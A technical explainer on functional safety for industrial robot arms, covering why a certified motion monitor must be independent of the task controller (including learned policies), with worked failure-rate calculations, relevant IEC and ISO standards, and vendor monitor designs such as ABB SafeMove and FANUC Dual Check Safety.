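# Independence between a robot's safety-rated motion monitor and its task controller

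## The task controller and the motion monitor that supervises it

An industrial robot arm usually has two control systems. The task controller determines how the arm moves to do its work, and may be a fixed program, a motion planner that computes a path, or a policy learned from data. The motion monitor measures the arm's speed and position and stops the arm if either goes outside its limits. Manufacturers build the monitor to safety standards, and an outside body, such as one of the German TÜV companies, usually certifies it. Task controllers are rarely built to these standards or certified. A person near the arm therefore relies on the monitor for protection, and the monitor can provide it only if the fault that makes the controller fail does not also disable the monitor.

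*Functional safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) defines functional safety as the safety that active systems using electrical, electronic or programmable technology achieve by responding to hazardous situations. The arrangement fits this definition. A fence around the robot also protects people, but it falls outside the definition because it does not detect anything or switch anything off.

### One command through an arm

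In one example, a learned policy running on a graphics processor controls a six-joint arm on a factory workbench. The policy takes in camera images and a written instruction to put brackets in the left-hand tray, and outputs motion commands. The tool may not move faster than 250 mm/s or enter a forbidden zone, a box-shaped space at the end of the bench where a worker loads parts.

The policy produces new target angles for the joints, for example, twenty times a second. The robot's control software fills in intermediate targets and sends them all, perhaps a thousand times a second, to the servo drives, the power electronics that feed the motors. Each drive compares its target with the angle measured by an encoder (a sensor on the joint or the motor shaft) and adjusts the motor current to reduce the difference. Nothing in this loop checks whether the motion is safe, so a drive tracks a target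 inside the forbidden zone as accurately as a target anywhere else.

The monitor takes the six measured joint angles, q, and computes the tool's position, p = f(q), from the known dimensions of the arm and tool. It computes the tool's velocity from the joint speeds, q̇, as v = J(q)q̇, where the Jacobian matrix J(q) describes how far the tool shifts when each joint turns slightly. The monitor then compares the magnitude of v with 250 mm/s, and p with the walls of the box. If the tool exceeds the speed limit or crosses a wall of the box, the monitor stops the arm through electronics whose design varies by product.

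A fixed speed limit on one joint is a poor substitute for a limit on the tool's speed, because the tool's speed also depends on how far the arm is extended. When the tool is 0.8 m from the axis of the base joint, a base rotation of 18 degrees a second is enough to move it at 250 mm/s. When the arm is folded so that the tool is 0.3 m from the axis, the same rotation moves it at only 94 mm/s.

The monitor does not consider what the policy was trying to do. It needs no camera image or model of the task, which helps keep it small enough for engineers to analyse thoroughly. But it therefore misses harms that break no limit, such as an arm outside the box pressing a sharp bracket into a hand at 100 mm/s.

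The arm also takes time to stop. Suppose the policy commands a lunge, and the tool passes 250 mm/s while accelerating at 5 m/s². If the monitor and drives take 20 ms to react, the tool travels 6 mm and reaches 350 mm/s before braking begins, and braking at the same 5 m/s² takes another 12 mm. These figures are invented, and a heavy arm at full speed needs far more room. But the monitor must always act while the tool is still at least the stopping distance from the forbidden zone.

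### Task controllers today

A conventional planner searches a geometric model of the surroundings for a collision-free path. When it produces a bad path, an engineer can read the code and trace the fault to a wrong model or a programming error. Faults in learned controllers are harder to trace. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) sort robot controllers into five levels: fixed programs; programs that adjust to sensor readings; specialised solutions for one problem on one machine; "foundational" models, which engineers pretrain broadly and then adapt to many tasks and robots; and generalist systems that need only an instruction or a demonstration, which they treat as not yet achieved.

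The policy in the example is a vision-language-action model, a prominent type of foundation model. It takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and generates low-level actions, such as joint velocities or motor commands. Kube and his two co-authors assessed 324 models capable of manipulation against 149 criteria for industrial use, and even the highest-rated model met only a fraction of them. A language model helped make the 48,276 judgements, with experts' judgements as a check, so the totals are a rough guide. Kube and his co-authors also find that the field has yet to build in safety systematically, among other things.

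Nobody simply certifies the policy, because a learned policy fits the certification process badly. Certification starts from a safety requirements specification, which states what each safety function must do and how dependably. For software, as Lundteigen describes, the requirements also cover the development process, programming methods and tools. A learned policy's behaviour comes from training data and a very large number of weights. No engineer wrote a rule for what the arm should do when glare hides the edge of the tray, so reviewers have no rule to check against the specification. Retraining also puts earlier test evidence in doubt.

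Engineers raised a milder version of this objection in the 1980s, when programmable controllers began to replace hardwired relays. Software was less transparent, and its faults could stay hidden until particular operating conditions triggered them. The general functional safety standard IEC 61508 of 1998 and its successors eventually addressed the objection by prescribing how people specify, write and verify the software, an approach that assumes somebody writes it.

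Another, simpler reason, which also applies to the conventional planner, is that the safety argument does not need a certified controller when a sound monitor is in place. Under IEC 61508, analysts count malfunctions of the ordinary control system as part of the machine's risk, then work out how much of that risk the safety system must remove. However, Lundteigen places a control function within the scope of functional safety if safety depends on it during normal operation. An integrator who relies on the policy to keep the arm away from the worker has therefore made the policy a safety function, and it must meet the requirements for one.

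### Safety functions, failures and integrity levels

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the European Union's new machinery law, defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. The example arm has two safety functions, the speed limit and the forbidden zone. Each must bring the arm to a safe state, which here is a standstill with no motor torque and the brakes on. A demand occurs when the arm breaks, or is about to break, a limit, so the monitor must act.

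If the monitor failed, the arm would sort brackets as well as before, and perhaps nobody would notice until the monitor next had to act. A failure that leaves a safety function unable to act when people need it is a dangerous failure. A loose wire that stops the arm for no reason is a nuisance, but the failure is safe.

Failures also differ in origin. Random failures come from wear and physical chance, such as a transistor shorting or a solder joint cracking, and engineers can estimate how often they happen. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design, software or maintenance, as when a technician enters a limit of 2,500 mm/s instead of 250. If the mistake is in the design, every copy of the product contains it and fails under the same conditions. Reliability calculations cannot always include such faults.

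Two scales grade how dependable a safety function must be. IEC 61508 and its machinery counterpart, IEC 62061, use the safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. ISO 13849-1 uses the performance level (PL), from a to e. Machine designers may use either. For a function that is called on at least once a year or runs continuously, both scales are based on the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH).

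| Dangerous failures per hour | SIL | PL |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 4 | – |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | e |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | d |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | c |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | b |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | – | a |

At the weak end of the PL d band, 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, an arm that works 6,000 hours a year would lose the safety function about once in 167 years. A fleet of a thousand such arms would have about six losses a year. Whether a loss hurts anyone depends on whether the safety function is needed before somebody finds the fault, and with a learned policy it may be hard to predict how often the function will be needed.

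A level requires more than meeting the hourly figure. Higher levels also have stricter requirements for hardware architecture, software, procedures and tools, and these requirements are the main defence against systematic failure. A monitor does not have PL d if its software was not developed to the standard, even if its components are reliable enough for that level.

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop removes power from the motors immediately, leaving brakes and friction to stop the arm. A category 1 stop uses the drives to slow the arm under control, then removes power once the arm is still. A category 2 stop slows the arm in the same way but keeps the power on so that the motors hold it in position, and something must keep checking that it stays there.

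Safe torque off (STO) is the drive function that cuts the power that produces motor torque, without relying on the motion software. It takes effect immediately in a category 0 stop and at the end of a category 1 stop. STO does not brake the joint, so a raised joint can sag under its own weight unless a mechanical brake holds it.

### What ISO 10218-1:2025 requires

ISO 10218-1:2025, the first part of *Robotics — Safety requirements*, sets the rules for the robot itself. It replaced the 2011 edition and applies to robots in workplaces closed to the public, not to medical, consumer or service robots. Part 2 covers the application that an integrator builds around the robot.

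Manufacturers now have to provide more than 20 safety functions, up from "just a few" before, according to Nelson Shea (2025) in *Warning! Explicit Content*. She led the ISO working group and works for the robot maker Universal Robots. The ISO standard has separate clauses on monitoring speed limits, limiting motion by software, monitoring standstill, and limiting stopping time and distance. A binding annex covers the safety functions. In *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview about the draft published by the controller maker KEBA, two of the company's specialists welcomed the annex for making clear which functions are mandatory and which are optional. They also said the rules were now clearer for manual operation at reduced speed, where a safety function must now monitor the speed of all but the weakest robots.

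The 2011 edition required every robot safety function to meet either PL d with a category 3 architecture or SIL 2 with a hardware fault tolerance of one. In ISO 13849-1, "category" refers to how a designer arranges the parts of a safety function, not to how the robot stops. In category 3, no single fault may disable the function, so designers usually use two channels, each able to stop the arm alone.

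That route remains open, but Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), working from the final draft in *New standards for industrial robots*, report that a manufacturer may also use PL d or SIL 2 with a PFH below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷. This limit is less than half the rate that PL d alone would permit, and corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 258 years of continuous running. They conclude that a category 2 design, which has one working channel and equipment that tests it at intervals, can now qualify. KEBA's product manager asked whether single-channel safety was coming to robotics. A low calculated failure rate is not equivalent to a second channel, because it covers only the faults in the calculation, while a second channel can still stop the arm after a fault that nobody foresaw.

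The new edition also sorts robots into two classes. A Class I robot has a moving mass of at most 10 kg, a top speed of at most 250 mm/s and a maximum force of at most 50 N, and its safety functions need only PL b or SIL 1. Ferraro and colleagues point out that a single channel without any monitoring can reach PL b. They also warn integrators that chaining a robot's PL b protective stop to a gripper's PL c stop gives a combined function no better than PL b when only the levels are known.

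The example arm is a Class II robot, like the great majority of robots, and not Class I, even though its tool moves no faster than 250 mm/s in service. The class depends on what the machine can do without any safety function, and this arm's motors could drive it much faster. Its speed limit therefore needs the stricter treatment.

Part 2 is consistent with this. It gives a default level for each safety function, and IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reproduces some of them: PL c or SIL 1 for the emergency stop, and PL d or SIL 2 for the protective stop and for reduced speed, which may not exceed 250 mm/s. A designer may depart from a default after a more comprehensive risk assessment. IBF Solutions calls the annex containing these defaults informative, while IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026) calls it normative, that is, binding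 on anyone who claims to follow the standard. In either case, the default for the example arm's speed limit is PL d.

### Legal status in Europe

ISO 10218-1 is voluntary in the European Union. However, if a manufacturer follows a standard that the European Commission has listed in the Official Journal as harmonised, authorities presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added the European version, EN ISO 10218-1:2025, to the list under the Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026.

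The listing came nineteen months after publication because of a legal dispute. According to IBF Solutions' *Current developments regarding ISO and IEC standards in the EU Official Journal*, ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, IEC, had gone to court over free public access to harmonised standards, and new international standards stayed off the list until after a settlement in autumn 2025.

The Decision left the 2011 edition on the list, so for now a manufacturer can claim the presumption of conformity under either the old blanket rule or the new requirements. The whole list lapses on 20 January 2027, when Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive. A standard will then need a new listing under the Regulation to give a presumption of conformity with it.

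## What independence means and why the safety argument needs it

An arm that conforms to ISO 10218-1 has safety functions of a known level, but the learned policy that drives it is still uncertified. The case for letting a worker stand beside it anyway has four premises:

1. The task controller may command any motion at any time.
2. A working monitor detects every breach of its limits, or the approach to one.
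3. A working monitor can always stop the arm in time.
4. Nothing that makes the controller misbehave also defeats the monitor.

If all four hold, the arm stays within its limits, apart from rare coincidences, and nobody has to certify the controller.

Engineers assume, without trying to prove it, that the task controller may issue arbitrary commands. No assumption is more pessimistic, so a bad policy cannot falsify it, and the same safety argument can cover a fixed program, a planner or a vision-language-action model. But the argument must cover more than motion commands, because the computer that runs the policy may also send network messages or write to the monitor's settings. The argument must allow for it doing so at the worst possible moment.

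The premises about detection and stopping concern only the monitor and the arm, so an engineer can test them with any controller by driving the tool toward a limit and measuring where it stops. In the bracket-sorting example, a heavier tool could lengthen the 18 mm stopping distance and make the premise about stopping false.

The safety argument assumes that nothing defeats both the task controller and the motion monitor. This assumption is the independence claim. Tests of the monitor alone cannot establish it because it concerns how the two systems relate, and an integrator can make it false by wiring or configuring a sound monitor badly. Without independence, safety depends on how often the controller's policy fails in ways that also defeat the monitor. Estimating that would require evidence about the policy's behaviour, which the monitor should make unnecessary.

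Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, represents the logic of the standard as a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to harm. On one branch, the equipment produces a hazard and the safety function fails to act or acts without effect. On the other, the safety function causes harm by acting wrongly, as when a needless power cut lets a raised joint sag onto a hand. If an analyst sets the safety function's probability of failure to 1, the tree gives the risk of the machine with no safety function. A fault that makes the policy command a lunge and also disables the monitor produces this case, leaving the worker next to an unmonitored arm for that demand, whatever the monitor's performance level.

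### The four conditions in IEC 61508-1

Clause 7.5.2.4 of IEC 61508-1 states this argument as requirements. It applies when failures of a control system place demands on a safety-related system and the designer does not want to designate the control system as safety-related too. The final draft of the first edition (IEC, 1997) sets four conditions.

First, data must support the dangerous failure rate that the designer claims for the controller. The data may come from operating experience in a similar application, a reliability analysis that follows a recognised procedure, or an industry database for generic equipment. A generic database doesn't cover a particular set of trained weights, and retraining makes earlier operating experience weaker evidence. An integrator can make the claim easier to support by choosing a very high rate. For example, trial runs can provide enough evidence for a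 claim that the policy breaks a limit once an hour.

The second condition is that the claimed rate may not be lower than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 11 years of continuous running. The controller may perform better than this, but the designer may not take credit for it. This rate is the upper limit of the SIL 1 band, so a lower claim would credit the controller with a safety integrity level it was not built to meet. If an integrator claimed that the policy breaks a limit only once in two million hours, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the policy would have to meet the requirements for SIL 2.

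Third, the designer must identify all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes of the controller and allow for them in the safety requirements. Analysts can easily miss one. In an example IEC gives elsewhere, they consider that a valve might fail open or closed, but only the detailed design reveals that the control system can also make it oscillate. A learned policy could also fail in an unforeseen way, by hovering at the edge of the forbidden zone and triggering a hundred stops a day. Each stop would be correct, but together they could wear out the brakes needed for later stops.

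The fourth condition makes the independence premise a requirement, since the controller must be separate and independent from the safety-related systems and any other protective measures. A designer who cannot meet all four conditions must designate the controller as safety-related, with a SIL that matches the claimed failure rate. If the controller is a learned policy, the designer then faces the certification problem again.

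The 2010 edition renumbered these rules. Fowler places the conditions in clause 7.5.2.6 and the rule about claims below 10⁻⁵ in 7.5.2.5. Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, so it is close to publication. The changes listed in IEC (2026) include a clarification about artificial intelligence in the scope, but the related requirements are limited to the hazard and risk analysis.

### Equipment that mixes safety and ordinary functions

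Part 2 of the standard has a companion rule for equipment that performs both safety functions and ordinary functions, such as a robot controller with safety functions built in. All of its hardware and software counts as safety-related unless the designer can show that the safety functions and the ordinary functions are sufficiently independent. For this purpose, a failure of an ordinary function must not cause a dangerous failure of a safety function. If an integrator ran the policy on the monitor's processor and could not show this independence, the policy and all its weights would have to meet the monitor's SIL.

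Similarly, when safety functions have different safety integrity levels (SILs), IEC requires designers to treat any parts that lack sufficient independence as belonging to the function with the highest SIL. IEC's basic guide to the standard (2004) gives a stricter rule, which applies the highest level to the entire safety-related system.

exida, a company that certifies safety equipment and advises its makers, describes how developers apply the principle to software. They treat all the software as equally critical until an analysis shows that a component cannot interfere with a more critical one. In the example monitor, the routine that compares the tool's speed with 250 mm/s is "safety critical", because a single failure there can lose the safety function. A routine that tests the processor's memory is only "safety relevant", because it takes a second failure to lose the function, and it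 may meet the requirements one level down. A routine that sends the speed to a display may escape the standard's requirements altogether, but only after analysts have worked through its likely failures and found none that disturbs the safety function. exida notes that this is usually easier to show for hardware, which designers can separate physically, than for software, where they must rely on measures such as separation in memory and processor time.

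### Four meanings of "independent"

The clause requires the controller to be "separate and independent" but doesn't define the phrase, and engineers use "independent" in at least four ways.

Independence can mean that no failure spreads from the controller to the monitor. Standards call this freedom from interference, and a failure that does spread is a cascading failure. For example, the policy's computer might crash and flood a shared network with messages, so the monitor's stop signal arrives late. The requirement applies only in this direction, because a monitor fault that halts the policy is a nuisance but does not endanger the worker.

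Independence can also mean that no single cause makes both systems fail. Suppose a technician replaces an encoder that the drive and the monitor both use, and enters its zero position 5 degrees off. The base joint then turns 5 degrees further than the policy commands. The tool, 0.8 m from the axis, ends up 70 mm inside the forbidden zone, but the monitor calculates that it is safely outside because its angle is wrong by the same 5 degrees. Neither failure caused the other, so a perfect barrier between the two computers would not have helped.

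Analysts who take the standard's vocabulary literally can overlook this kind of fault. The volume of definitions, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), defines a common-cause failure as one that affects two or more channels of a multiple-channel system. The task controller is not a channel of the safety function, so a team could list every common cause inside the monitor and never consider one that the monitor shares with the controller.

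Two events A and B are statistically independent if P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). IEC calls failures dependent if the probability of both exceeds this product, which can happen even when no single event disables both systems. Suppose a workshop is hot for a tenth of its working hours, and the policy's errors and the monitor's faults occur only in the heat. Averaged over the year, the policy causes a demand in one hour in 100, and the monitor is out of action for one hour in 100,000. In the hot hours, these rates are one in 10 and one in 10,000. Even if the heat affects each system separately, a demand and a monitor outage coincide in one hot hour in 100,000, or one working hour in a million. Multiplying the yearly averages gives one in ten million, a tenth of the actual rate. Theorems about separately written programs describe the same effect, with difficult inputs in place of the heat.

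Finally, "independent" can describe the people who judge the design. IEC (2010) sets minimum levels of independence for functional safety assessors, and the third edition adds similar requirements for assurance activities. A TÜV certificate on a monitor is evidence that someone outside the manufacturer examined it, but not that the monitor is independent of the policy, which the assessor may never have seen.

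The safety argument requires that the motion monitor and the task controller have no cascading failures between them and no common causes of failure. Statistical independence matters when multiplying their failure probabilities. Independent assessors make the evidence more credible without changing the design.

### Two channels that receive the same false position

A design can have redundancy inside the monitor without independence between the monitor and the controller, or the reverse. Suppose a monitor has two processors from different manufacturers, each able to cut the motor power through its own switch. To save wiring, the designer has the motion planner send the tool's position to both processors every 10 ms. Each processor calculates the tool's speed from successive positions, checks position and speed against the limits, and confirms that the other processor has reached the same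 result.

If the planner's position estimate freezes when the tool is 100 mm outside the forbidden zone, the planner keeps commanding the tool forward because it calculates that the tool has not yet arrived. Both processors receive the same unchanging position and calculate a speed of zero. Their results match, so the cross-check, which can detect only a disagreement, does not detect the fault. The tool enters the zone at whatever speed the planner commands. The same fault therefore creates the demand on the monitor and prevents the monitor from responding to it.

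An integrator has to trace where each channel gets its position data, because a drawing of the monitor's electronics would not reveal the problem. If a solder joint cracked in one processor, the other could still stop the arm, as a category 3 architecture requires. The label "two-channel" doesn't show where the data comes from either, because the IEC allows "channel" to mean a complete system or only a portion of one, such as the sensors. One of its diagrams shows a two-channel system with a single sensor and a single actuator.

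Conversely, a monitor with one processor, its own encoder and its own power switch has no redundancy, so a single cracked joint can disable it. But the planner's frozen estimate cannot affect the monitor, which does not use that estimate.

Fowler criticises safety practice in parts of the transport sector for focusing on how reliable safety systems are and neglecting how much risk they can remove. The robot monitor with two processors and one source of position data is an example of the same mistake. Its electronics may rarely fail, but it removes none of the risk from a frozen position estimate.

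### What a shared fault adds to the risk

A short calculation shows how much a shared fault can matter. Let d be the number of demands per hour, u the probability that the monitor is unavailable for some unrelated reason when a demand arrives, and c the fraction of demands whose cause also disables the monitor. A hazardous event here is a demand that the monitor does not meet, whether or not anybody is in the way. The rate of hazardous events is then

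h = d × [(1 − c) × u + c] ≈ d × (u + c)

because u and c are both small.

Suppose the policy causes 10⁻² demands per hour on the monitor, and the monitor is unavailable with probability 10⁻⁵. If no demand shares a cause with the monitor's failure, hazardous events occur at a rate of 10⁻² × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ per hour. If one demand in 10,000 comes from a fault that also disables the monitor, that adds 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, making the total rate 11 times as high. The table gives the results for other fractions, assuming a fleet of 1,000 arms that each work 6,000 hours a year.

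| Demands with a shared cause | Hazardous events per hour | Hazardous events per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 61 |

A monitor might fail dangerously once in a million hours and have self-tests that find the fault after ten hours on average. It would then be unavailable for about ten hours in every million, which gives u = 10⁻⁵. Without the tests, each fault would stay hidden until the next demand, about 100 hours later, and would then lead to a hazardous event. The rate of hazardous events would equal the monitor's own failure rate, 10⁻⁶ per hour, however often the policy created a demand.

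This is one reason for grading frequently used functions by their hourly failure rate. This monitor is one of them, since it would face about 88 demands a year if it ran continuously, so an assessor would not grade it by u. The lowest probability of failure on demand that IEC allows for a single system with at most one demand a year is 10⁻⁵, so the example does not start from a poor monitor.

Better electronics do little to reduce the total once a shared cause dominates. With one shared demand in 10,000, a second channel that cut u from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ would lower the total by only about 9%, from 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

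A better policy may not help either. Suppose retraining removes 99% of the ordinary demands but does not affect the shared fault, which lies in an encoder setting or a power supply. Ordinary demands now cause almost no hazardous events, but the shared fault still causes 10⁻⁶ per hour. Its share of all demands has risen from one in 10,000 to about one in 100. An engineer should therefore set a limit on the hourly rate of shared-cause demands, because their share of all demands changes whenever the policy does.

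### How much independence is sufficient

IEC gives a more explicit test of independence in the clause on dividing risk reduction among several protective systems. A designer may treat them as independent if they meet all these conditions:

- They use totally different approaches to achieve the same result.
- They use different types of equipment.
- They share no parts or services, such as power supplies, whose failure could make all of them fail dangerously.
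- They share no operating, maintenance or test procedures.
- They are far enough apart that foreseeable failures of one do not affect the others.

The clause compares protective systems with one another, not with a task controller. But if an engineer applied it to the example arm, the arm would not meet it, because its controller and monitor use the same encoders and the same technician may well maintain both.

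Even if the systems fail the test, the designer may still treat them as independent if an analysis shows that they are "sufficiently independent". According to a note, this means that the probability of a dependent failure must be "sufficiently low" compared with the safety integrity that the systems need. If the requirement is 10⁻⁶ per hour, the weak end of PL d, one shared demand in 10,000 uses up the whole allowance in the example, and one in 100,000 uses up a tenth of it. The standard gives no ratio, so the designer and the assessor have to decide whether a tenth is low enough.

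The requirement itself depends on judgement, because it comes from a decision about which risks are tolerable. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, objects that the standard defines tolerable risk by "the current values of society" without specifying who accepts the risk or how anyone might determine those values.

The probability of a dependent failure may also be impossible to calculate. Many of the most important shared causes are systematic, such as a wrong encoder setting or a mistake in the specification. IEC (2010) acknowledges in its introduction that the probability of systematic failures cannot generally be quantified. It lets a designer claim that a safety function has achieved its target once it meets all the standard's requirements. For such causes, the case for sufficient independence rests on qualitative arguments about the design and the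 people who maintain it.

Gathering enough operating data to support these arguments takes a long time. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one demand in 100,000 has a shared cause, an operator would need about 300,000 consecutive demands with no shared cause. If each arm produces one demand every 100 hours, the fleet of 1,000 arms would need five years to reach that number, and its owner would probably retrain the policy several times in that period.

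IEC requires operators to document when and why each demand on the safety-related system occurred and how the system performed. If they take this information from the monitor's own log, they will miss the demands that matter most here, because a monitor that receives a false position records no demand. Finding those cases requires a separate measurement of where the arm went, or a person who happens to see it inside the forbidden zone.

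## Separate channels from the sensor to the motor power

A frozen position estimate in the planner cannot affect a monitor that reads the encoders itself. But the monitor also has to evaluate the reading and cut the motor power. If any of these steps depends on the task controller, a controller fault can prevent the shutdown.

In one possible design for the example arm, each joint's encoder sends its signal along two paths, one to the drive and one to the monitor. Inside the monitor, processors A and B each check the tool's position and speed against the limits. They also exchange results, and either processor stops the arm if the results differ by more than a small tolerance. Processor A controls a contactor, a heavy-duty switch in the power supply to the drives. Processor B controls the drives' STO inputs, which block the switching pulses that a drive needs to make a motor turn. The motors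 produce torque only when the contactor is closed and the STO inputs are live, so either processor can stop the arm alone.

Both switch-off paths work by removing a signal. The contactor stays closed only while processor A powers its coil, and the drives produce torque only while processor B holds their STO inputs at 24 V. A cut wire or a dead processor therefore stops the arm. *Safe collaboration with ABB robots* (Behnisch, 2008), an ABB white paper, applies the same principle to signalling. A robot inside a hazardous zone sends a 0 to the safety relay and a robot outside it sends a 1, so a broken wire has the same effect as a robot in the zone.

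Switches can also stick, for example when a contactor's contacts weld together, so the monitor has to check that each switch opens. FANUC's *R-30iB Mate, R-30iB Mate Plus Controller Maintenance Manual* lists an alarm for a contactor that stays closed after a command to open. It also warns technicians not to reset an alarm about duplicated circuits until they have found and repaired the fault. An arm running on one good circuit may have no protection once that circuit fails too.

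The motion software is not part of this chain. It can command the drives to move, but the command has no effect while the contactor is open or the STO inputs are at 0 V.

### The ISO 13849-1 categories

ISO 13849-1 sorts architectures into five categories, according to how the safety function behaves when one of its parts fails.

| Category | Architecture | Effect of a single fault | Highest PL |
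|---|---|---|---|
| B | One channel, with parts suited to the conditions | Can disable the function | b |
| 1 | One channel, with well-tried parts | Can disable the function, but is less likely to occur | c |
| 2 | One channel, with equipment that tests it at intervals | Can disable the function until the next test | d |
| 3 | Usually two channels that check each other | Does not disable the function, though it may stay hidden | e |
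| 4 | Usually two channels with more thorough checks | Does not disable the function, even if it stays hidden and further faults follow | e |

A microprocessor does not count as a well-tried part, so category 1 mostly suits relays and switches. Categories 3 and 4 differ in how they treat hidden faults. If processor A's contactor welds shut and the self-test misses it, the arm still stops through the STO inputs, as category 3 requires. If the STO path then fails too, nothing stops the arm. Category 3 allows some combinations of faults like this. Category 4 requires the monitor to detect the first fault by the next demand or, if that is impossible, to keep working despite the accumulated faults.

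The task controller's behaviour matters in category 2 because the standard ties the testing rate to the demand rate. The equipment should test the channel at least 100 times as often as demands occur, unless it can run the test when a demand arrives and still stop the arm in time. If a policy causes one demand every 100 hours, the channel needs a test at least every hour. If the policy keeps the arm near the edge of the forbidden zone and triggers 100 stops a day, the channel needs at least 10,000 tests a day, or one about every nine seconds.

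Categories 3 and 4 cover faults in the parts that carry out the safety function. They set no performance requirements for a task controller outside that function, and they do not forbid the monitor from sharing an encoder or a power supply with it. The standard requires measures against causes that affect both channels, but this requirement refers to the monitor's own two channels.

However, the category's requirements apply to any part that the safety function depends on, whatever the designer calls it. In the earlier design, both processors received their position from the planner, so the planner is a safety-related part. The design does not meet category 3 because a single fault in the planner disables the safety function.

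### ABB SafeMove

SafeMove is ABB's family of position and speed monitoring functions. The first version ran on a separate safety board in the robot controller. ABB's *Installation and Commissioning, IRC5* instructs the technician to run the measurement cables from this board to the axis computer, which is part of the motion control system, and to power both from one split cable. ABB's *Repair activities, controller IRC5* shows network links from the board to the axis computer and to the main computer, which runs the robot programs. The separate board therefore shared a power feed and a measurement system with motion control.

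Later versions moved closer to the main computer. ABB's *SafeMove2 Product Overview* (2017) describes a small plug-in card in the main computer that replaced the separate unit, and lists independence from the application running on that computer as a feature. ABB's *Functional safety and SafeMove* (2025) describes a safety controller that is standard in every robot controller. One of the two certified units that contain it, the DSQC1095, is itself a main computer.

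The current design works in these steps:

1. The main computer calculates a target angle for each motor and sends it to the drive system and the safety controller at the same time.
2. Resolvers, a type of rotary sensor, measure the actual motor angles. The drive system sends these to the safety controller via the main computer, in a separate process from the targets.
3. Because a resolver measures the angle only within one revolution, the drive system and SafeMove each count the revolutions.
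4. The safety controller, which has two processors, compares the measured angles with the targets and checks that any lag is within a permitted range.
5. It also compares the robot's position and speed with the configured limits, and stops the robot if it breaks one.

ABB bases its category 3 claim for drive system supervision on a comparison between the target and the measurement. One channel consists of the drive system, motors, resolvers and measurement system. The other is the target, which the motion software on the main computer supplies.

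This arrangement handles bad commands well. If the policy sends the tool into the forbidden zone, the target and the measurement agree, but the measured position breaks the limit and SafeMove stops the arm. The comparison also exposes a stuck resolver, because the target keeps changing while the measurement does not.

A fault in the main computer that corrupts both values is harder to detect. If it froze the targets and measurements going to the safety controller while the drives kept receiving new targets, the frozen values would agree and both would be within the limits. ABB describes a further check that the squares of the resolver's sine and cosine signals add up to about 1, but a frozen pair of valid signals would pass it. A message counter added at the drive would reveal the freeze. ABB's account of the safe design does not mention one, so an integrator who relies on the main computer's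 independence should ask how the safety controller detects stale data.

### FANUC Dual Check Safety

The robot maker FANUC also puts its monitor inside the robot controller. FANUC's *Dual Check Safety Function Operator's Manual* (2012) describes two independent processors that check the position and speed of the motors, compare their data, and can shut down motor power through two independent channels. The controller periodically tests its safety hardware and software so that hidden faults do not accumulate.

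The FANUC patent application *Emergency stop circuit* (Hashimoto, Chino and colleagues, 2005) describes two emergency-stop lines, each with its own contactor, and two processors that can each control one of the contactors. When a processor opens the contacts in a line, that line's contactor loses its current and cuts power to the motor.

FANUC claims category 3 and PL d for the position and speed checks, and category 4 and PL e for the emergency stop. It gives a dangerous failure rate below 8.76 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for the system. That rate would fit the PL e band, but a low failure rate alone does not raise the position and speed checks above PL d.

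The monitor shares several parts with motion control. It uses only the sensors built into the motors, and it uses the same robot dimensions and zero positions as the motion software. The two systems probably also share the main board, since the procedure in FANUC's maintenance manual for a failed safety input circuit is to back up the robot programs and then replace that board. The safety limits are stored in a separate area of memory, and the controller checks that they are intact.

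When FANUC calls the two processors independent, it means independent of each other, so they could still run motion software. *Robot controller* (Kato and Shirahata, 2001) describes an earlier FANUC design in which a servo processor writes the measured positions into memory shared with a host processor, and the host looks for abnormal position, speed or acceleration. Both processors are part of the ordinary robot controller. FANUC America's *FANUC Dual Check Safety (DCS)* refers to "redundant, certified safety processors" in the current product, which suggests that they are dedicated to safety but does not rule out other work.

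### Monitoring inside the servo drives

Some manufacturers build the monitor into the drives or attach it to them. This needs little extra wiring because the drive already receives the encoder signal and contains the power electronics. A European Patent Office patent document describes a safety module that plugs into a motor controller, monitors the motor, and cuts off its torque when a signal from a safety controller requires it. Besides safe torque off (STO), many drives can enforce a speed limit or check that the motor is standing still.

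But each drive monitors only its own joint. Suppose the arm is stretched out straight, with the tool 0.8 m from the shoulder axis, 0.5 m from the elbow axis and 0.2 m from the wrist axis, and the three axes are parallel. If every joint turns the same way at 10 degrees a second, the joints contribute 140, 87 and 35 mm/s to the tool's speed. The tool moves at 262 mm/s, which exceeds the limit even though each joint's contribution is below it. A single drive also can't detect whether the tool is inside the forbidden zone, because that depends on all the joint angles.

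A robot that limits tool speed needs a central safety controller to collect the angles from the drives. The drives then act as the controller's sensors and switches, and the network connecting them to the controller becomes part of the safety function.

| Design | Where the monitor runs | Parts that motion control also uses |
|---|---|---|
| Early SafeMove | Separate board in the robot controller | Measurement system, power cable |
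| Current SafeMove | Safety controller inside the robot controller | Resolvers, drive system, main computer |
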